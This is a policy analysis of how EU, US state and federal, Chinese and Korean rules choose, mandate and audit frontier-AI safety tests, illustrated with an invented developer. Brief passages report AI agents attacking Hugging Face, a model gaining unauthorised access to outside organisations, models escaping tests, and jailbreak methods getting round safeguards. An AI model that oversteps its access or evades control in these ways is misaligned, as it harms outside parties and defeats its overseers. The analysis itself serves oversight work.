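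The March 2024 version of SB 1047 used benchmarks for the same purpose. The Commission's power to add smaller models partly addresses Newsom's objection to the final bill. Neither the article nor the annex specifies a test or a score, so a developer with a strong model trained on 8×10^24 operations can't tell from the text whether the Commission will designate it.

### The AI Office's power to run its own tests

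Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether a company complies when its documents are not enough to judge. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that passes its own tests might therefore still fail a harder one chosen by the Office.

In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Cornelißen sets out how this power fits with the Commission's others:

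| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

If an evaluation under Article 92 raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also fine companies for refusing access or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

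Staffing limits how often the office can use this power. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If one team spent 20 business days on each of the four listed risks in turn, it would need 16 weeks per model, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

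The office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as an adviser whose work includes model testing. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents.

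### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It still prefers to try these dialogues first and uses its formal powers when they are not enough.

The AI Office's formal powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA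 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Those questions match some of the Code's most detailed rules, so the office seems to be checking the quality of testing as well as whether the paperwork exists.

Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model earlier in the year. The tests may therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, and they aren't evidence that the AI Office has used its compulsory power under Article 92.

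In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after two incidents that summer. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

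Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents ran mostly on an unreleased research model, so the company could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to that model. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that a company can't wait until release to assess them.

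Both arguments have support in the text. If the exclusion applies, the Act has a serious gap, because testing a model with its safeguards switched off is one of the riskier things a developer does. The Code's signatories have promised to assess risks during development as well, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They may produce the first official answer on whether the exclusion applies.

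### Do standardised protocols exist?

Critics of Article 55 point out that it required "standardised protocols" before any existed. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models had appeared by early December 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, wrote on 2 December that the AI Office expects these companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

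European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that work is late too. Lawfare notes that the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards would be ready. The EU has since postponed those duties to 2027 and 2028. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, so the EU is enforcing Article 55 without the standards that the article seems to rely on.

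The Act foresaw this and lets companies rely on the Code in the meantime. This largely answers the charge of unfairness, because companies can find out what regulators expect, but it doesn't standardise the tests. Two signatories can design different biology tests, run them carefully and still report results that nobody can compare. A harmonised standard could solve this by naming a common test. Following it would remain voluntary, but the presumption of compliance would give most companies a strong reason to do so.

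When Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that parts of the Code went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about external evaluation. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the Act's introductory recitals present internal and independent testing as alternatives, but the Code normally requires outside testing.

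Supporters can answer that the Code is voluntary and that Meta may prove its compliance another way. How much freedom this gives companies depends on whether the AI Office accepts a thorough internal evaluation from a company that hasn't signed, or treats the Code's requirements as the minimum for everyone. In the second case, the Code would become binding without a vote in the European Parliament. No public decision has yet shown which approach the office will take.

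Other critics thought the Code too weak and argued that successive drafts had watered down external evaluation. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did leave out key performance indicators, a useful way for officials to check promises against numbers, and stated that none should be expected in the final version. The drafters strengthened the reporting duties instead. Outside testing before release remains the default in the final text, so the critics' case depends on how easily developers can use the exceptions.

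### Larkfield under the EU rules

Larkfield's model is far above the EU's compute threshold, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. To sell the model in the EU, Larkfield must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. Suppose it signs the Code.

Suppose also that Larkfield's threshold for stronger safeguards is 50% on its in-house biology test, and that the model scored 48% with a margin of error of four points. SB 53 would let Larkfield report a pass. The Code requires Larkfield to apply a safety margin, and it would be hard to justify one that didn't account for the test's margin of error. Larkfield would probably have to add the safeguards or run a better test.

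Larkfield couldn't rely on its in-house test alone, because an independent evaluator would also have to test the model unless one of the exceptions applied. Larkfield's own testers would need to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions and try the tricks a capable attacker would use. That might raise the 48% well above 50%.

The AI Office would see the score, the threshold, the test's design and at least five sample answers. If the leading researchers in the field considered trials with beginners necessary, it could ask why Larkfield had run none. If the replies didn't satisfy it, the office could test the model itself. A European reader of Larkfield's website might still learn no more than a Californian one, because the published summary can leave out the score.

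If Larkfield had refused to sign, it could have proposed its own method, but it would have had no agreed checklist to cite. It would have had to persuade the Commission that an in-house test with a result this close to the threshold was adequate.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3% of its $2 billion turnover is $60 million. That is a fifth of what it spent on training, sixty times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, and twice SB 1047's maximum for a first violation. If Larkfield were a start-up with no revenue, the maximum would still be €15 million.

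The Commission would have to consider the breach's seriousness and duration, so the fine for a first offence might be far lower. But Article 101 covers negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, even if nobody was hurt. In the EU, unlike in California and New York, choosing an easy test could itself be a violation.

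## Who checks the tests that developers choose?

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its plan. It can miss problems that an adequacy audit, which judges the plan itself, would find. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a multiple-choice virology exam before every release, and always does. An auditor checking only compliance will find nothing wrong, but one judging adequacy might object that the exam is a poor guide to what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

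Auditing a company's compliance with its framework is much easier than auditing whether the framework is adequate. The auditor compares the framework with the company's records and doesn't need an opinion about how dangerous the model is, but this kind of audit can't correct a developer's poor choice of test. To judge adequacy, auditors need their own view of which tests work, and they have to defend it against a company that knows the model better.

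| Measure | Did the developer follow its plan? | Was the plan good enough? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Yearly audit | Partly, through the duty of reasonable care | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Yearly audit from 2030 | No | Audit dropped before passage |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final versions | No audit | No audit | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | No | Law |
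| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audit twice a year | Same audit | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly audit for large developers | Report at least every six months for very large developers | Since revised |

The EU's Code of Practice instead has independent evaluators test the model themselves, with some exceptions.

### The Illinois audit

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, and the legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in late May 2026. When the governor signed it in July, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois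 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act doesn't require audits until 2028.

The legislature amended the audit clause late in the process. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified who may act as auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The legislature made these changes in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

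The act is vague about how to conduct audits. They must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors must have "demonstrated competence". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but AI safety has nothing comparable yet. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the act also doesn't expressly let any Illinois agency write the missing detail into rules. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk, considers the clause well designed but doubts that a state government has the staff to run a technical audit programme for companies based elsewhere.

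### The June draft in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the director of CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. These verifiers would check compliance with the law and also assess whether the developer's efforts were adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft built on the Illinois audit by adding this second assessment. The audits would take place twice a year, and the draft would shield verifiers from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

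CAISI would have become a regulator outside NIST, with $100 million a year in funding. The Commerce Department could also have set rules for the "minimum quality" of frameworks and of the reports that accompany a model. No state law gives an agency that power as clearly. Bullock cites xAI to show why that power matters. The company complies with SB 53 even though its framework is cursory.

The draft's weakness was that it didn't make clear whether a developer had to act on the verifier's advice after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and handed over its records might have been free to ignore the advice.

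### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the same two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there when the page was last updated.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide the work between two kinds of auditor. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit by a competent auditor, who would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the fee could not depend on the result.

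A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would also have to hire a licensed verifier to continually assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. This assessment would cover models that only the company's own staff use.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan listing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use and explaining how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision.

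Under this procedure, developers would still choose their own tests, but a verifier would also apply its own methods, which a government official would have approved. Congress would not have to name a benchmark in the statute, and verifiers could replace outdated benchmarks. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

A verifier would get prompt access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit the developer placed on its access. The compliance auditor would get similar access, but the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's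 premises.

### What would follow a bad finding

Each assessment report would go to the under secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The report would have to list any weaknesses and recommend corrections. After that, the bill sets a tight timetable:

- within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do
- within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough
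- within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government the key findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce earlier findings or after a safety incident. If new information undermined a favourable report, the verifier would have seven days to say so.

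But the bill does not clearly require the developer to fix anything. It lists the violations that carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, such as refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting something important in one. Ignoring an opinion that the developer's safeguards are inadequate is not on the list. The under secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and might try to use them to make the recommendations binding. Bullock warned about this kind of solution when he reviewed the June draft, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

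The July bill added a much stronger remedy for the worst cases. If a verifier concluded that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

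The reach of this power depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed disasters. Read literally, the definition would cover a modest risk that exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A developer would argue in court that "imminent" must mean more than that. On the narrower reading, neither of the two remedies would cover a model with clearly inadequate safeguards but no emergency.

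### Which audit would Larkfield face?

Larkfield, the invented developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, scored 48%, with a margin of error of four points, on its own biology test, which had a threshold of 50%. Under Illinois law, its auditor would confirm in 2028 that the company had run the promised test and stayed below the promised threshold. Larkfield would pass unless its framework mentioned margins of error.

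Under the June draft, a verifier would also have asked whether a two-point gap means anything when the margin of error is four points. Under the July bill, Larkfield would not have faced that question. If it had spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, it would have been a large developer, but its audit would have covered only compliance. If it had spent $800 million, it would have needed neither an audit nor a framework, but it would still have had to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents.

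The thresholds direct the few capable verifiers to the companies with the most powerful models, but the bill would also have stopped the states from filling the gap.

### Replacing the state laws

For three years, the June draft would have preempted, or overridden, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. She faced more after the draft was published. Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the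 bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Bullock made the most detailed case against the clause. He thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written. His objection depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating". He expected them to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not allow states to. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule for chatbots if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock listed laws in Texas, California and Colorado that he thought would almost certainly be struck down, most of which have little to do with catastrophic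 risk.

He worried even more about laws that states had not yet passed. States have found it far easier than Congress to legislate on AI, and a three-year block would cover 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable. He would have accepted federal audit, transparency and incident rules that replaced only the state laws on those subjects.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that a federal framework must replace it. This is not very convincing for the three existing laws. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. A company can write one framework for all three and add an auditor for Illinois. The argument gets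 stronger if later state laws diverge, but Bullock wants states to remain free to pass those later laws. The two sides mainly disagree about whether future state laws would be worth their cost.

The July bill came close to Bullock's swap. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but the bill's wording would let a state argue that duties it already imposes are not "new". Unlike the June clause, which would have expired after three years, the narrower July clause had no end date.

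The July clause expressly covered disclosure of the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests, so New York's new AI office could not have made companies publish their scores. It also covered any state duty to let outsiders evaluate a model. It did not plainly cover a law that orders developers to run a test, or one that bans the release of a dangerous model. A state might therefore have been able to pass the strictest parts of SB 1047 but not the milder parts of SB 53. To dispute this, developers would have pointed to another sentence in the bill, which protected state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers over "evaluation, or release".

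The narrower clause won over some critics. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the clause and the strong audit provisions "should inspire confidence". The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for independent, mandatory audits, safety standards set by the government, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

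### Trahan's revised bill

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Because the two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, also leave those laws in place, Hashim and colleagues call the change a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

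The change answers Bullock's main objection and meets one of the coalition's demands. The federal law would not stop a state from requiring Larkfield to have a framework and an audit. But the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not give the coalition the government-set rules it asked for. It may also be harder to pass, because Obernolte had long campaigned for preemption and the original compromise gave it to him in return for federal oversight.

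### Are there enough auditors, and who pays them?

Few organisations can examine a frontier model competently, and strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because many people with the right skills work for AI companies or depend on them for income. The July bill seems to have been written with a shortage in mind. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would not begin until a year after the under secretary had licensed one that could take on a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, such as a biology trial, but would remain responsible for it. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers existed and whether they could meet demand.

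These are sensible ways to start a new profession, but they mean the duty might never begin if nobody qualifies. The White House wants frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so the market for auditors will be tested early, even without a statute.

The conflict of interest is harder to solve. Under the Illinois act, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock predicts that auditors will lower their standards as they compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Only the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster would then discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves its work without scrutiny.

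The July bill relied on licences instead. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill also made verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small verifier might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the immunity leaves the public dependent on the under secretary to notice poor work and act.

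Developers would still have picked their own verifier from the licensed list, so a verifier with a reputation for leniency could have attracted more clients. Congress could remove this incentive to be lenient by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charged developers a fee to cover registration costs.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

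A compliance audit largely avoids the problem of standards because the auditor checks the developer against its own plan. If that plan is vague, the auditor has little to check.

Judging adequacy requires an outside standard, and the July bill set one: "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards would meet it if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $2 billion of benefits a year and sees a 1% yearly chance that it will contribute to an attack costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so on a simple calculation the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $3 billion and the model fails. A verifier can't tell from any virology exam whether the chance is 1% or 3%. The standard also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than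 a less useful one.

Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, sees the lack of a fixed test as a strength. It wants Congress to set one public goal, license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Fathom believes this would avoid the problems of "poke and sniff" meat inspection, and that is a good argument against writing a benchmark into the statute. It does less to show that verifiers would agree with each other, since two of them could use different approved methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Competition would improve methods only if the under secretary rewarded accuracy more than clients rewarded leniency. The bill required minimum standards for assessments, so much would have depended on how demanding the under secretary made them.

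### Evaluators inside the companies

While Congress debated, two companies voluntarily gave outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

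OpenAI followed in November with a post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People who work inside a company all year may learn more than an auditor who visits once to check documents. They can see a worrying result soon after it appears and ask why the company chose one test over another, which the Illinois audit does not require anyone to do. Working inside both companies could help METR compare their methods, as far as confidentiality allows. METR's presence at both is also a sign that few groups can do this work.

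The July bill would have given verifiers more power over developers, though less close contact with them. A developer could not have narrowed the scope of an assessment by agreement, the government would have received each report at the same time as the developer, and the under secretary could have reviewed excessive redactions. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

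## Which measures name the tests or let government choose them?

China comes closest to writing the test into the rule. Its standards for chatbots and similar services set how many questions a provider should ask and what share of the answers must be acceptable. South Korea lets a minister decide the testing method. In the United States, federal officials test some frontier models by agreement, and three proposals in Congress would make government testing or approval compulsory.

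| Measure | Who designs the test | Pass mark in the text | Effect of a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, national standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Provider, in a fixed format | At least 90% acceptable answers | Service doesn't comply | In force since November 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Company, by methods a minister sets | None | Minister can order corrections | In force since January 2026 |
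| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies | None announced | None announced | Voluntary for companies |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | None | None | Sent to committee; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | None announced | Regulator can refuse approval | Introduced 3 December; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | None announced | Government can block the model | Discussion draft |

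### China's question banks

China's rules apply to generative AI services for the public, whatever the size of the model. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for these services provides for a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a 2024 document from the standards committee TC260 supplied a clear standard for that assessment.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include trade secrets, privacy, defamation and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

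The provider writes its own bank of test questions. The document recommends at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides what the remaining 870 are about.

The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people judge the service's answers. It repeats this test with a keyword search and again with a classifier, which is software trained to sort content. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

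A separate test measures refusals. The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also draws at least 300 from a bank that the service should answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a service can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. American frontier laws don't check for excessive refusals, so a model that refused every biology question would look safe under them.

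*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard that followed, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps these figures but merges the keyword and classifier checks. The 90% pass rate is in the main text, while the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The prefix GB/T means the standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials can still use it when deciding whether to register a service, so a provider that ignores it risks being denied registration.

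### A chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, offers a chatbot in China and tests it by the 2025 methods. Reviewers read 1,000 answers and find prohibited content in 80, which gives a pass rate of 92%. Software checks another 1,000 and flags 95, for a pass rate of 90.5%. Both results exceed the minimum.

The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, three more than the minimum. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer, which is over the limit of 15. A service must achieve every expected result in the section on model output, so Larkfield fails that section because its chatbot is too cautious. Under the 2024 document, the overall conclusion would have been that Larkfield "partially" met the requirements, and the company would have had to explain how it planned to fix the problem.

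Larkfield's 90.5% result came from a sample of 1,000, so chance alone can move it by almost two points in either direction. Another sample might have put it below 90%. The standard doesn't require a safety margin for this sampling error.

Larkfield also wrote the questions. China's standard sets the format, the sample and the pass mark, but not the questions themselves, so two companies that both report 92% may have used very different ones. The 2024 document lets a provider run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If the provider runs it, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign the report. The signatures make senior staff answerable for a false result, but they don't affect how hard the questions are.

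The 2025 standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but the EU's Code of Practice suggests keeping test questions out of the training data.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

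### Prohibited answers and dangerous abilities

Chinese tests measure what a service says to its users, while American and European frontier rules are mainly about what a model could help someone do. The two overlap a little, since the Chinese list includes the promotion of terrorism and a provider might include questions about weapons. But a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would get full marks if it declined to share that knowledge. Larkfield's score of 48% on its own biology test would not count in the Chinese assessment.

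The pass mark doesn't suit catastrophic risks well either. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still comply. That may be tolerable if the answers are insulting jokes, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon. A single answer to a determined attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so an average over ordinary questions is the wrong measure.

The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard has no corresponding section.

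China's example shows that a government can put sample sizes and pass rates into an AI standard. A small company can work out what such a standard requires, which is hard under a duty of reasonable care, and expecting providers to update their questions every month is a sensible way to keep the test from becoming outdated. But the example is weaker evidence that governments could set similar tests for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer can judge an answer about ethnic minorities by reading it, while finding out whether an answer would help a beginner grow a virus may require a laboratory trial. Coglianese and Lazer's condition for regulating outcomes, that they are easy to measure, is much closer to being met in the Chinese case.

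### South Korea's ministerial notice

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American laws in what it covers. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree put the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of all these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article names no test or dangerous ability and sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a system.

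The act then requires the minister to publish a notice on how companies are to carry out these duties. This is the important difference from California, where no agency can fill in the details of SB 53. A Korean minister could recommend or require a particular method for all large models, and replace it when a better one appeared, without another vote in the National Assembly. The drawback is that the duty will be only as demanding as the notice, and a minister who wants to attract AI companies could keep the notice general.

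The penalties for neglecting Article 32 are small. The government first orders the company to correct the problem, and if the company ignores the order, it can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), or about 0.001% of Larkfield's annual revenue. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### What CAISI tests by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The government can choose its own tests under these agreements, but companies take part voluntarily. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Washington Examiner notes that the centre exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and that the House's June 2026 draft would have written it into law. Without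 a statute, a later secretary could presumably close it.

A government tester can compare developers on the same tests. In its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI ran the same benchmarks on DeepSeek's models and American ones. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Readers could not have made this comparison from the companies' own reports, because each company would have chosen its own requests and methods.

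A government tester is independent of developers but may have its own interests. CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, so a foreign company might reasonably ask whether CAISI would publish an equally unflattering comparison of American models. Publishing the questions and methods would help answer this, though not for tests that involve weapons.

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* reports that CAISI had no funding for its role under the order unless Congress approved it. The House draft would have had CAISI evaluate frontier models for three years. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI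 to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

The executive branch has also gone beyond voluntary reviews. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu refers to White House clampdowns in the summer of 2026 on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So the government can sometimes act against a model without a testing statute, but it lacks a settled procedure that specifies which test results would lead to such action and how a developer could contest it.

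### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a compulsory programme in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up the programme. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request.

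The Energy Department is a reasonable choice to run the tests because it oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has staff who may lawfully know which answers about such weapons are dangerous. A private company can't build a realistic test from classified facts. The department could also give every developer's model the same test, which would fit the bill's call for "standardized and classified" testing.

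The bill names no test, but it describes how good the tests must be. They must match or exceed the techniques that people are expected to use against models in the real world, and red-teamers must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, outside experts would also carry out classified assessments.

The department would have to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines very broadly. They include loss of control, which covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions and so, read literally, a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which a red team can hardly measure before release. In practice, officials would have to choose a few of these risks to test for, and that might matter more than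 which tests they use.

A developer that didn't take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. If Larkfield refused to take part for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million, which is the highest fine SB 1047 would have allowed for Larkfield's first violation.

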